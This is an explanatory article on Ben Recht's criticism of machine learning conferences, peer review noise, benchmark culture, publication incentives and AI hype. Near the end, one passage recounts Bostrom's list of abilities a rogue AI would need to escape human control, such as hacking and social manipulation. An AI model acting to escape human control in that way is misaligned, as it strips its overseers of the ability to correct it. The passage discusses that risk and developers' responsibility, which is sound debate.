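# Ben Recht on machine learning conferences, peer review and academic culture

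## How machine learning conferences publish research, and who Ben Recht is

Machine learning is the part of computer science concerned with programs that learn a task from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Most of its prominent research appears at conferences. The three most important are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, or NIPS until 2018), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Ben Recht, a machine learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, won one of NeurIPS's main prizes in 2017. He now argues on his blog, arg min, that the big conferences mostly produce lines on CVs.

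In most sciences, researchers give talks at conferences, and the more important publication comes later, in a journal. Computer science conferences review and publish full papers themselves, and most of those papers never go on to a journal. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, call such conferences "a terminal publication venue" and note that researchers often rank them as high as journals or higher. A conference paper therefore matters roughly as much to a machine learning researcher's career as a journal article does to a biologist's.

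The field does have journals, such as the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and the newer *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which take submissions all year round. But researchers who publish in them still want the conference audience. NeurIPS (2026) runs a Journal Track for them, and this December researchers will present 88 journal papers there, 64 of them from TMLR, alongside the conference papers.

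### From deadline to decision

NeurIPS set 6 May 2026 as the deadline for submitting a paper's full text and all supplementary material. Every author needs a profile on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions and reviews.

The program committee then has to find reviewers. Software does much of the matching, and conflict-of-interest rules in the NeurIPS handbook prevent a paper from being reviewed by the authors' relatives, PhD advisers or co-authors from the last three years. Reviewers can also bid for papers they would like to read, but members of a "collusion ring" can bid for one another's papers and recommend accepting them. In NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the chairs explain that they therefore relied less on bids and more on the matching software, which probably introduced a different kind of noise.

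The rest follows a calendar that NeurIPS published for 2026:

- From 29 May to 25 June, reviewers read their papers, write assessments and give scores. Emergency reviewers fill gaps in July.
- The area chair, a senior reviewer who oversees a batch of papers, writes an initial summary judgement, or meta-review. Area chairs are piloting this step in 2026, and NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* presents it as guidance for authors before they reply.
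- On 22 July the authors see the reviews. They have five days to write a reply, the "rebuttal".
- Authors, reviewers and area chair discuss the paper for a week. The reviewers and the area chair then carry on for another week without the authors.
- By 17 August the area chair writes the final meta-review.
- On 24 September, twenty weeks after the deadline, the authors learn the decision.

Scores alone don't decide which papers are accepted. Senior area chairs supervise the area chairs, and the program chairs try to hold everyone to the same standard, which they call calibration. In 2025 the NeurIPS chairs often sided with an area chair who argued for a paper the reviewers disliked. They also rejected some highly rated papers because an area chair had found a serious flaw the reviewers missed. And they noticed that some reviewers raised a score just to end the back-and-forth with the authors,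 then stayed silent or critical in the private discussion, which an outsider couldn't tell from the final scores.

If the committee accepts the paper, its authors usually present it with a poster. NeurIPS 2025 had 5,290 posters and 87 talks, according to its fact sheet. If the committee rejects the paper, its authors can send it to the next conference, with or without revising it. The wait is rarely long, since ICLR meets in spring, ICML in July and NeurIPS in December.

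The acceptance rate depends on whether it counts papers withdrawn before a decision. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting, and authors withdrew 5,042 of them. ICLR gives a rate of 27.4 percent, which is the 5,355 accepted papers divided by all valid submissions. It accepted about 39 percent of the 13,763 papers that stayed in until a decision.

### How much the conferences have grown

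NeurIPS had 1,354 attendees in 2010 and 8,008 in 2017, and about 26,000 people registered in 2025. Submissions have grown at least as much. The numbers below come from the organisers, except for ICLR's 67 papers in 2013, which come from a table that the AI researcher Denny Zhou posted on social media and Djoerd Hiemstra (2026) passed on.

| Conference | Earlier submissions | Recent submissions | Accepted in the recent year |
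|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS (main track) | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | 5,290 (24.5%) |
| ICML | 6,538 (2023) | 24,661 (2026) | 6,552 (26.6%) |
| ICLR | 67 (2013) | 19,525 (2026) | 5,355 (27.4%) |

ICML nearly quadrupled in three years. Its 2026 submissions had 76,159 authors between them. (Recht's own posts put ICML 2026 at over 33,000 submissions, well above the organisers' count.)

According to Hiemstra, ICLR 2027 drew 60,000 submissions, which would be triple the 2026 figure. Zhou wrote that this was more than in all previous years combined. Both statements come from social media, not from the organisers, so the exact number is uncertain.

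Journals are also receiving many more submissions. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, by the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (June 2026), cites reports that the journal TMLR now receives 500 submissions every 19 days, compared with about every 60 days in the past. TMLR has announced a cap on submissions per author.

More papers need more reviewers, and experienced ones are scarce. In 2025, the NeurIPS chairs had to recruit more first-time area chairs from people who had volunteered. They also point out that a new topic may have hardly any experts yet, so even an experienced reviewer can lack the knowledge to judge a paper on it.

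### Reciprocal reviewing

Conferences deal with the shortage of reviewers mainly through reciprocal reviewing, which requires people who submit papers to review other submissions. ICML's 2026 rules require each paper's authors to nominate a qualified reviewer, and anyone with four or more submissions must serve as a reviewer, area chair or organiser. Authors can apply for exemptions.

If every paper needs four reviews and adds one reviewer, each reviewer has to write four. In 2026, ICLR's 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four each. The number of reviewers now grows with the number of papers, which volunteering could never guarantee. But many people review because they have to, so the organisers need a way to make them do it properly.

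Conference organisers can penalise poor reviewing by rejecting the reviewer's own papers. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, they may reject every paper by an author who misses reviewing deadlines or hands in poor reviews, whatever the merit of those papers. NeurIPS has a similar policy, and in 2025 its chairs reversed decisions on 11 papers because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. In 2026, ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of all submissions, because 398 reciprocal reviewers had broken its rules on using large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The rejections also affected those reviewers' co-authors.

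### Ben Recht

Recht is himself a machine learning researcher. His research combines optimization (finding the choice that minimizes or maximizes some quantity) with statistics and randomized algorithms. In the Safari Books Online interview *Benjamin Recht*, he also discusses his work with two control theorists, whose field engineers associate with aircraft and manufacturing. His blog takes its name from optimization notation, in which arg min *f*(*x*) means the value of *x* at which *f* is smallest. His 2026 book, *The Irrational Decision*, is a history of how mathematicians came to treat rational choice as a calculation about risk that a computer could carry out.

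The paper that matters most for this story is "Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines", which Recht and Ali Rahimi published at NIPS in 2007. A kernel machine makes predictions by measuring how similar data points are to each other, using a function *k*(*x*, *y*). With *n* data points the standard method needs a table of *n*² similarities, which is hopeless when *n* runs into the millions. Rahimi and Recht's trick was to describe each point by *D* random measurements instead, chosen so that

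$$k(x,y) \approx \frac{2}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} \cos(w_j \cdot x + b_j)\,\cos(w_j \cdot y + b_j).$$

Here the *w*'s are random draws from a distribution that depends on *k*, and the *b*'s are random angles. The method works for similarity functions that depend only on the difference between *x* and *y*. A plain linear model fitted to those *D* numbers then gives nearly the same results, and for a fixed *D* the table grows in proportion to *n* rather than *n*². Recht likes this sort of result, a short mathematical explanation of why a method that needs little computation works.

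### The alchemy talk

Ten years later the paper won the conference's Test of Time award, the only such award listed in NIPS's *opening remarks* for 2017. Rahimi, by then at Google, gave the acceptance speech, which he had written with Recht. He told the audience that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017).

The comparison was to a craft whose practitioners get results by trial and error without knowing why. Much of the talk dealt with gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, which repeatedly measures the network's error and slightly adjusts its parameters in the direction that reduces it. Rahimi showed cases where the procedure behaved strangely. In two of them, changing only the order in which the computer added up numbers led to a drastically different solution.

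Within days, Rahimi and Recht published a follow-up, *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), partly to make corrections. One of their examples turned out to be a software bug that rounded a setting of 0.999 to 1, causing divisions by zero. Rahimi had also skipped a line on stage that praised batch normalization, a popular training technique, for working "amazingly well in practice", and without it that part of the talk had sounded dismissive. They also regretted the phrase "rigor police". They had meant an inner voice that asks whether an explanation goes deep enough, and did not want theorists to police the field.

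The addendum clarifies that by rigour they meant better experiments much more than extra theorems. They thought too many researchers took experimental work to mean beating benchmarks (shared tests with a score) or trying things until something worked. Instead, they wanted machine learning researchers to run controlled experiments to find out what causes what, as physicists do with puzzling systems. They had observed that practitioners adjust their models until the usual training methods work well with them. A better training method, one that reduces the error on the training data faster, can then do worse on new data, because everyone has picked models that suit the old method. Someone who looks only at final scores could easily conclude that the old method has some special advantage, a mistake that controlled experiments might help prevent.

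Yann LeCun of Facebook, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the talk was insulting and, worse, wrong. He argued that engineering usually comes before theory, as when people built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. Researchers had once dropped neural networks for over ten years because nobody could guarantee that training them would succeed, even though they worked, and had turned to methods with tidier proofs. LeCun compared this to looking for lost car keys under the street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. His list of the tidier methods includes "1957-style random feature methods", which looks like a dig at the prize-winning paper. He added that if Rahimi was unhappy with the state of understanding, he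 should work on it himself.

The history is fair, but it is mostly a reply to a demand for theory, which wasn't quite what Rahimi wanted. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he wrote, "Math for math's sake won't help." He saw a teaching problem. People like LeCun had built good intuitions by running more experiments than almost anyone, while newcomers met whole systems that seemed to work by magic. Rahimi wanted the experts to pass on what they knew as simple experiments and simple theorems. He had tried to fix the problem himself with a small group but found the task overwhelming, and his talk was a plea for help.

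Not every theorist took the comparison to alchemy as an insult. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (Windows on Theory, 2018) remarks that alchemists apparently made plenty of useful discoveries, and its author describes early cryptography to his students as alchemy too. The argument also led to concrete proposals. In spring 2018 Rahimi and several collaborators presented a paper at ICLR that documented examples of the problem and suggested remedies, as Hutson reported for *Science* in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*. One remedy, according to the excerpt on MindBlog (2018), was the ablation study, in which researchers remove the parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes. In *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning*, Forde and Paganini (2019) worked out what borrowing from particle physics might involve. Researchers would state a hypothesis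 before the experiment, then estimate how far incidental choices, such as the dataset or the random starting point, could shift the result. Since many papers skip that estimate, Forde and Paganini found it plausible that a significant share of claimed records could not be told apart from no improvement.

In 2017 Rahimi and Recht asked individual researchers to hold themselves to a higher standard. Recht now criticizes the conferences themselves. In *Microconferences*, Recht (2026) describes ICML and NeurIPS as a mix of job fair and "CV padding" whose verdicts are no better than coin tosses. He does not believe that more rules can fix the reviewing, since each new rule makes the process more mechanical and so easier to hand over to an LLM. He wants academics to give small meetings of perhaps 10 to 30 people, which he calls microconferences, the kind of credit they now reserve for publications.

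## Why so many papers are written: benchmarks, career metrics and hype

Machine learning researchers share data and code, then compete for the best score on a common test. Recht credits this practice with much of the field's progress, but he traces the large number of papers to it too, because it makes papers easy to produce and employers count them. He also connects researchers' taste for impressive demonstrations with the hype around AI.

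### Evaluation as the only foundation

*Benchmarking Culture* (2026) is Recht's blog summary of a talk he gave in March 2026 at a conference on AI and culture. He opened with a slide from 2003 that describes machine learning as prediction from examples. A researcher has inputs X, such as photographs, and outputs Y, such as the names of the animals in them, and writes a program that predicts Y from X while assuming as little as possible about how the two are related.

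It is hard to know whether a machine learning program will work on examples it hasn't seen. Recht cites the philosopher David Hume's argument that no proof can take us from past cases to future ones. So researchers hold back some examples and count how many the program gets right. Recht is describing this practice, not complaining about it, when he writes that machine learning "has no foundation beyond evaluation".

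Recht defines evaluation as measuring the difference between what people said they expected of a system and how it performs. He thinks that when people like numbers, evaluation turns into optimization almost automatically. An evaluation that has to look fair to everyone needs a number, and one that covers many situations needs an average. Once people have an average to report, they try to raise it. Machine learning methods are designed to raise averages, so they do very well on such evaluations.

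A successful paper, on Recht's account, shows that Y is predictable from X by some method M, and that readers should be impressed. The opposite paper, "Y is not predictable from X", persuades nobody. The reason is partly logical. If *t* is the score that would count as success, the two claims are

$$\exists M:\ \text{score}(M) \ge t \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall M:\ \text{score}(M) < t.$$

One working method proves the claim on the left, but no number of failed experiments can establish the claim on the right, because it covers every possible method, including those nobody has thought of yet. Recht expects some high school student to change the rules slightly, succeed, and gloat about it on Twitter.

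Narrower negative claims are easier to check. Anyone with the code can test whether a method reaches the score its inventors reported, and *Position* (2025), co-written by the statistician David Donoho, proposes a conference track for refutations. Still, a field that mostly rewards positive demonstrations has no natural limit on how many papers it can produce, because researchers can keep testing new methods on old datasets and old methods on new ones.

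### Frictionless reproducibility

Donoho named the practice that makes these demonstrations convincing "frictionless reproducibility" in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023). It means that researchers share their data, share their code, and compete on a common challenge.

Donoho contrasts this with an older standard, "in-principle reproducibility", under which scientists published some of their code and data and described the remaining details in the paper. Anyone who tried to repeat the work ran into undocumented steps or choices the original researcher had made by hand. Psychology still has this problem. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a large replication analysis in which 38 percent of the shared code was unusable and only 31 percent of the workflows reproduced. In machine learning, by contrast, a stranger can often download a project and rerun it with little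 effort.

Donoho thinks this explains the sudden speed of progress much better than an "AI Singularity" does. The statistician Andrew Gelman found the idea sensible, and in *Frictionless reproducibility; methods as proto-algorithms* (2023) he describes it as the flip side of the unreplicable research that did so much damage in social psychology.

Recht agreed with Donoho in his essay "The Mechanics of Frictionless Reproducibility", which looks at why the practice works and what its drawbacks are. He compares it to distributed optimization, in which many computers search for a good solution at once and share what they find. In research, one lab posts code with a better score. Other labs download it, change something and run the test again, and everybody can see from the leaderboard which version to start from next. Most changes fail, but each failure takes little effort, and successes spread.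 Nobody needs to know why a change helped, which was the complaint made in the 2017 alchemy talk. In *Metascience of pull requests* (2025), Recht regrets that many people around the field would rather develop more statistical tests than find out why this works so well.

Recht also sees value in leaderboards. He credits the ImageNet challenge, a contest in labelling photographs, with the field's switch to neural networks, and he notes that scientists declared protein folding solved because DeepMind's AlphaFold did so well in a competition. That work led to a Nobel Prize. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes an earlier case. In 1987 the US defence research agency DARPA ran its first speech recognition benchmark, and the most advanced AI systems failed to beat supposedly "dumb" statistical methods. The result was correct, which counts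 in the benchmark's favour, but the embarrassment helped bring on a long drought in AI funding.

The article is an interview with Moritz Hardt, who wrote a machine learning textbook with Recht. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable, and he studies why they have driven progress anyway.

### Did the competitors just learn the test?

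By the late 2010s, researchers had spent almost a decade comparing models on the same ImageNet test images. The obvious worry was that, even without cheating, they would keep the ideas that happened to suit those images and drop the others. Leaderboard scores could then rise steadily while the models got no better at recognizing other images.

Recht tested this with Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could, collecting new photographs from the same website and having paid workers check the labels. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny images, then ran existing models on both new test sets.

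Scores fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet drop was equal to about five years of progress, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. A one-point lead on the old ImageNet test became a lead of about 1.1 points on the new one, and a one-point lead on CIFAR-10 became about 1.7 points.

Those ratios matter more than the drop. The newer models' lead grew on the new images, when it should have shrunk if it came from quirks of the old test images. The team concluded that the new photographs were probably slightly harder than the originals, despite efforts to match them. When they chose the images on which the workers agreed most strongly, scores returned to roughly the old level.

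This is good evidence for Recht's view of competition, at least for image recognition. Over a decade, the contest selected models that really were better, although the leaderboard scores were misleading about how good they were. A lead of a fraction of a point could still be luck, so the study can't settle whether any single record was real.

### Publishing becomes the game

In "Too Much Information" (2023), Recht asks what happens if researchers treat publication as a benchmark. When he graduated, a candidate for a faculty job needed one good paper, but typical applicants to Berkeley now have about 50 from venues like NeurIPS and ICML. He calls this "overproductivity" and worries that it is a by-product of frictionless reproducibility.

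Recht compares publishing to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats the ones that earn a reward. For researchers, the action is submitting a paper and the reward is an acceptance or a citation. Each attempt is now quicker, because researchers can turn a casual conversation into a shared online document the same day and modify someone else's code instead of writing their own from scratch. Google Scholar then makes researchers' citation counts public.

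Two of those scores, the h-index and the i10-index, favour many modestly cited papers over one highly cited paper. A researcher's h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* of their papers have at least *h* citations each. The i10-index is the number of their papers with at least ten citations. Someone with 50 papers, each cited ten times, has an h-index of 10 and an i10-index of 50. Someone with a single paper cited 10,000 times scores 1 on both. Total citations would favour the second person, but a hiring committee that glances at the other two numbers would get the comparison badly wrong.

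Colin Raffel describes the same pressure in *Throwback Thursday*. He recalls that after each round of decisions, the leadership at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI labs, would email everyone to celebrate the number of accepted papers. He also saw many applicants for PhD and master's programmes who had already published several papers at top conferences. Professors find these applicants tempting because they may start publishing soon after they arrive. Future applicants then conclude that they need papers before they can begin learning how to do research.

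In *The Great AI Weirding*, Delip Rao extends Recht's argument to companies. He says many industry labs set a minimum h-index for applicants, and some recruiters filter even ordinary engineering candidates by how many papers they have published and how recently. He also describes "leaderboard inversion". Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, first ranked entries to individual contests, then combined the results into a ranking of the contestants. Someone who only wanted to try a problem ended up with a public score that an employer could look up.

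Conferences fit easily into this system. *Reversing the Fossilization of Computer Science Conferences*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a major conference as a yearly exam for its field, in which examiners have good reason to reject a paper with a promising but unfinished idea. A committee that cared mainly about science might publish the paper, because the idea could matter more than the flaws.

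This evidence is all testimony, so we can't tell from it how much of the growth in submissions comes from career pressure. The field has also gained a lot of people. ICML's 2026 meeting had about three times as many submitting authors as submissions. Even with an average of five authors per paper, each person would be on only about 1.6 submissions. The applicant with 50 papers is therefore probably not typical of the people submitting, and a limit on the most prolific authors would not affect most of them. Recht's argument can still hold, since many newcomers may be submitting because a first paper has become a requirement for entry. But career pressure would then be increasing the number of people who feel they must publish, as well as how much each of them publishes.

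Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt offered this diagnosis before Recht's blog posts. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), they suggested that flawed papers might come from rapid growth, too few experienced reviewers, and incentives that favour citations, attention and start-up opportunities over scholarship, though they said the causes were uncertain. Recht puts more weight on the incentives and argues that the field's best research practice made them so easy to follow.

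### Would a better metric help?

In *The Quantification Trap* (2026), Recht addresses whether universities could fix the problem by counting something else. He argues that when an organisation is too large for its leaders to know everyone's work, they ask for numbers, which are easy to pass upwards. The numbers have authority because everyone follows the same rules for producing them, which makes them seem objective. People then try to maximize figures that somebody invented to simplify communication. In *Microconferences*, Recht adds that we forget the quantities were "ad hoc and artificial in the first place". He argues that a paper in *Science* carries prestige because other academics want papers in *Science*.

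Recht doesn't deny that counting has benefits. Common measures let strangers coordinate and make it possible to ask whether a policy helps people on average. They also limit experts' discretion, which he lists as a cost but which could equally be a benefit. A professor who ignores publication counts may rely on recommendations from friends instead, and an applicant from an unknown university might prefer to be judged by the count.

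The political scientist Kevin Munger took up the problem a week after Recht's microconference post, in *Academia as a d-index measuring contest* (2026). He quotes an old joke, "Deans can't read, but they can count", and proposes his own measure, the k-index. The piece is at least partly a joke too, but the measure's design is worth considering.

Munger wants a score that nobody can maximize by doing one thing over and over, so no single component can contribute more than a quarter of the total. The components with the most weight are citations to papers a person wrote alone, citations to their work on research methods, and recent activity. A smaller component divides a paper's citations by its number of authors, so five co-authors of a paper with 100 citations get credit for 20 each. Citations to recent work count more than those to older work, and working alone and reaching other disciplines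 each earn a little credit.

Dividing by the number of authors removes the reward for adding one's name to a friend's paper, unless the friend returns the favour. But several of Munger's components overlap, so a recent, single-author paper on methods earns credit under most of them at once. Ambitious scholars would soon notice this, and journals might then receive a great many such papers. Munger may well want more of them. In that case, the k-index would be a choice about what sort of scholar to encourage, which fits Recht's claim that deciding what to count is political.

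Rao doubts that any replacement would last, because people will learn to optimize whatever committees adopt. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. Recht declines to design a new counting system for the small meetings he favours.

This is in some tension with his praise for benchmarks, which are also ad hoc numbers that people compete to raise. The 2019 study suggests that one difference is whether the numbers can be tested. Recht and his colleagues could collect new photographs and check that the leading models still led. Nobody has a comparable test for careers, because a university can't rerun a decade with different hires to see who produces better ideas. A better metric could correct particular unfairnesses, such as the credit for large author lists, but without such a test a university would have trouble knowing whether it had started to reward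 the wrong people again.

### From shared scores to press releases

Recht says that in the last decade AI developers also moved from scores on agreed datasets to claims about general ability. He traces this change through OpenAI's language models. OpenAI tested GPT-2 on fairly standard tests. The evaluations for GPT-3 were vaguer, but the paper still had tables of scores. For GPT-4, Recht writes in *Benchmarking Culture*, "We got a press release formatted like a paper." In it, OpenAI boasted of the model's results on standardized exams, and excited news coverage followed.

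According to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026), AI developers now establish what their models can do mainly through press releases and company blog posts that highlight results on benchmarks they selected. These announcements largely define the state of the art for both researchers and the public.

This keeps the competition but drops much of the sharing. Outsiders can't inspect the data behind a closed model or rerun its training. Recht points out that even when a company releases the finished model, researchers can learn only so much from adapting it without knowing what it was trained on. The developer may also have seen the test questions, or picked the tests on which its model did well. The safeguards that made ImageNet rankings trustworthy are weaker here, and the commercial reward for a high score is far larger.

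In *Microconferences*, Recht blames industry interest and the pursuit of metrics for the state of the big conferences. He thinks a mishap at an industry party is more likely to get attention than a paper is to change the field. An accepted paper can help a student get a well-paid job at a company, and the company's announcements then attract more students to the field.

### Can a leaderboard judge generative AI?

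Recht ends *Benchmarking Culture* with a prediction that people will judge generative AI "with our wallets" and that no leaderboard will help. He says programmers' experiences and managers' "fever dreams" already decide how people rate coding agents, and he mocks nonprofits that claim to measure such systems objectively. He adds that these nonprofits get their money from the same sources as the AI companies. Shared funding could be a reason to check the nonprofits' methods, but it doesn't show that their measurements are wrong.

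Measurements now show a very large rise in AI models' ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks. It estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year.

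The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to the test Recht asks for. AI agents attempt freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

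These results count against the strong form of Recht's claim. A leaderboard can measure something buyers care about and show it changing quickly, but a particular firm can't learn from it whether a subscription is worth the price. By definition, a model still fails half its attempts at tasks as long as its time horizon, and on most Remote Labor Index projects the best agent still falls short of the human. Good tests are also getting harder to write. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, says the field has a much clearer recipe for raising scores than for creating meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

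Sales are also a flawed measure of whether a product is useful. If managers buy on fever dreams, as Recht says, then sales partly reflect hype. A company may buy an AI product because its competitors did, and find out only later whether it helps.

Recht readily admits that the technology works. In *The Reverent in the Right* (November 2026), he calls coding agents "amazing technology" and says Anthropic has helped to remake software engineering completely. He concedes that the AI critics he has recommended since 2019 would not have expected automated coding to work so well. But he objects to what companies say about where the technology leads, and he still calls their visions of superintelligence vile.

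Recht argues that many AI forecasts are better read as design documents. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six abilities that a rogue AI would need to escape human control, including hacking, social manipulation and technology research. Recht thinks Anthropic is building a machine to have those abilities while presenting the outcome as inevitable. His argument is a good reason to hold developers responsible for what they choose to build, but a weaker reason to doubt the forecasts, because developers with enough money and talent can build what a design document describes, as they did with automated coding.

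Automated coding also affects the supply of papers. Raffel (2026) gave a coding agent a few existing papers and a generic outline of how research is done, and reports in *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* that it could produce a plausible workshop submission after a few hours of computing. When Recht complained about overproductivity in 2023, a researcher who wanted 50 papers still needed people to write them.

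## How papers are reviewed, and why Recht thinks more rules will not help

In *Microconferences*, Recht calls acceptance at the big machine learning conferences "indistinguishable from coin flipping", though the share of papers accepted is roughly fixed. In *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (March 2026), he predicts that ICML will approve a "random subset of 20-25%" of its submissions. NeurIPS organisers have twice tested whether acceptance is random by having two committees review the same papers.

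### Two committees, the same papers

The first test took place in 2014, when the conference was still called NIPS and had 1,678 submissions. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), the program chairs in 2014, describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. They picked 170 papers at random and split the reviewers into two groups, which independently took those papers through the whole review process. Four of the papers dropped out before the end.

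Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) repeated the test as program chairs in 2021 and reported the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*. The reviewers in both years did not know which of their papers another committee was also judging.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
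| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |
| The same share if decisions were pure chance | 74% | 77% |

So about half the papers at either conference would have been different with other reviewers. But in 2021, a paper accepted by one committee had a 49 percent chance of being accepted by the other, compared with only 15 percent for a paper the first had rejected. If the committees had picked papers at random while accepting the same share, both figures would have been about 23 percent.

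People also cite a worse figure for 2014. In *The NIPS Experiment*, the computer scientist Eric Price calculated that each committee had rejected 57 percent of the papers the other accepted, compared with the 77.5 percent expected from pure chance. Price knew that the committees had disagreed on 43 papers, but assumed that each had accepted its target of 22.5 percent, or 37 to 38 papers. They actually accepted 43 and 44, which lowers the figure to about half. Even that is uncertain, because it depends on so few papers. Cortes and Lawrence think the share of one committee's accepted papers that the other would also accept could be anywhere from 38 to just over 60 percent.

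Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. In 2021 the chairs showed area chairs and their supervisors what the other committee had written. In 48 percent of the answers, they said the paper could have gone either way, and in only 7 percent did they admit that the other committee was right. The committees' choices were closest to random when they picked papers to honour with talks or "spotlights". One chose 29 papers and the other 25, and they agreed on three.

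Careless reviewing can't explain all of this. Cortes and Lawrence split each score into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here *y* is the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i*, *f* is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, *b* is how generous the reviewer generally is, and *ε* is that reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After removing *b*, they found that *f* and *ε* contributed about equally to the variation in scores. Even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time when Beygelzimer and colleagues asked them to rank the papers they had written together.

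Agreement wouldn't prove that the committees were right, either, since two committees that both judged papers by the number of references would agree perfectly. So seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers. Among the 414 accepted papers, citations had no significant correlation with review scores (0.05). Among 680 rejected papers they could trace, there was a weak correlation (0.22). They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. I would put less weight on the result for accepted papers, since their scores are all fairly high and a narrow range makes any relationship harder to detect. Still, one rejected paper now has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

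Both experiments predate the recent surge in submissions. In *The Review Lottery* (2026), independent researcher Feilian Huang estimates how often committees would disagree in later years. Huang used public ICLR scores to model how much reviewers differ, then simulated two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20 to 25 percent of papers, with no robust trend from 2017 to 2025. When Huang checked the method against the 2021 experiment, it somewhat overstated reviewers' consistency. The data end before the 2026 conferences.

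Recht therefore overstates his case. The committees did find real differences between papers, mostly by rejecting weak ones. But the decision on a decent paper near the borderline can fairly be described as a coin toss, and someone counting papers on a CV can't tell which ones were accepted by luck.

### Why noise rewards resubmission

Price's rule of thumb is that reviewers reliably reject half the papers and toss a coin for the rest. This roughly fits the 2014 result, but so do other splits, including one in which a few papers are certain to be accepted.

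As an illustration, suppose a conference accepts 22.5 percent of its submissions and always rejects the worse half. Each paper in the better half then has a 45 percent chance. If the authors send it unchanged to three such conferences, the chance that at least one accepts it is

$$1-(1-0.45)^3 \approx 0.83.$$

If every paper had the same 22.5 percent chance of acceptance each time it was submitted, a paper submitted three times would have a 53 percent chance of getting in at least once. Resubmitting the same paper would be pointless if all committees agreed.

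Suppose 1,000 new papers are each submitted up to three times, and the better 500 have those same 45 percent odds each time while the worse 500 are always rejected. The better half needs about 930 submissions and the worse half needs 1,500. At four reviews per submission, that makes about 9,700 reviews, compared with 4,000 if each paper were submitted once. Most of the extra work goes into papers that never get in, but their authors may not know that their papers are in the worse half. In 2021, the median NeurIPS author predicted a 70 percent chance of acceptance, when the real rate was about 26 percent.

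Real authors can revise their papers between attempts, but they sometimes have little time to do it. Cortes and Lawrence found that 72 of the papers NIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared at AAAI, a general AI conference whose deadline came six days after NIPS sent out its decisions.

Authors in this illustration also gain nothing by turning a passable paper into an excellent one, and would do better to write a second passable paper. Jessica Hullman describes a "review death spiral", in which noisier reviewing makes it more tempting to submit sloppy work, which gives reviewers more to do. Sloppy work gains nothing if reviewers catch every bad paper, as in the illustration, but it does as well as any other work if acceptance is pure chance. Overworked reviewers could move a conference from the first situation towards the second.

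### The checklist

The 2021 chairs also introduced a checklist of questions about reproducibility, ethics and social impact, which authors must submit with every NeurIPS paper. Recht attacked it on his blog in July 2025. By his count, it had grown to 3,800 words, twice its original length, with three times as many items. The chairs had called it experimental, but he noted that they had no control group.

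Recht was especially annoyed by the rules on error bars, which show how much a result might vary by chance, for example if someone trained the same model again from a different random starting point. The 2021 checklist had one question about them, which he thought fair enough. In 2023 the organisers added statistical significance. By 2024 they had written a long paragraph telling authors, among other things, to say which source of variation the bars captured and whether they showed a standard deviation or a standard error.

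Recht argues that nobody has shown that these rules improve papers. He points out that some tests of LLMs have only 15 questions, so readers can look at the answers, and that it is interesting if a machine solves even one. In *Metascience of pull requests*, he adds that systematic errors matter more than sampling errors. For example, if the test questions were in a model's training data, its score will be misleading however carefully the researchers calculate the error bars. Recht would require only that authors share their code, data and models, so that readers can try a method for themselves. The checklist doesn't require authors to release code, which Recht blames on the companies that publish at NeurIPS.

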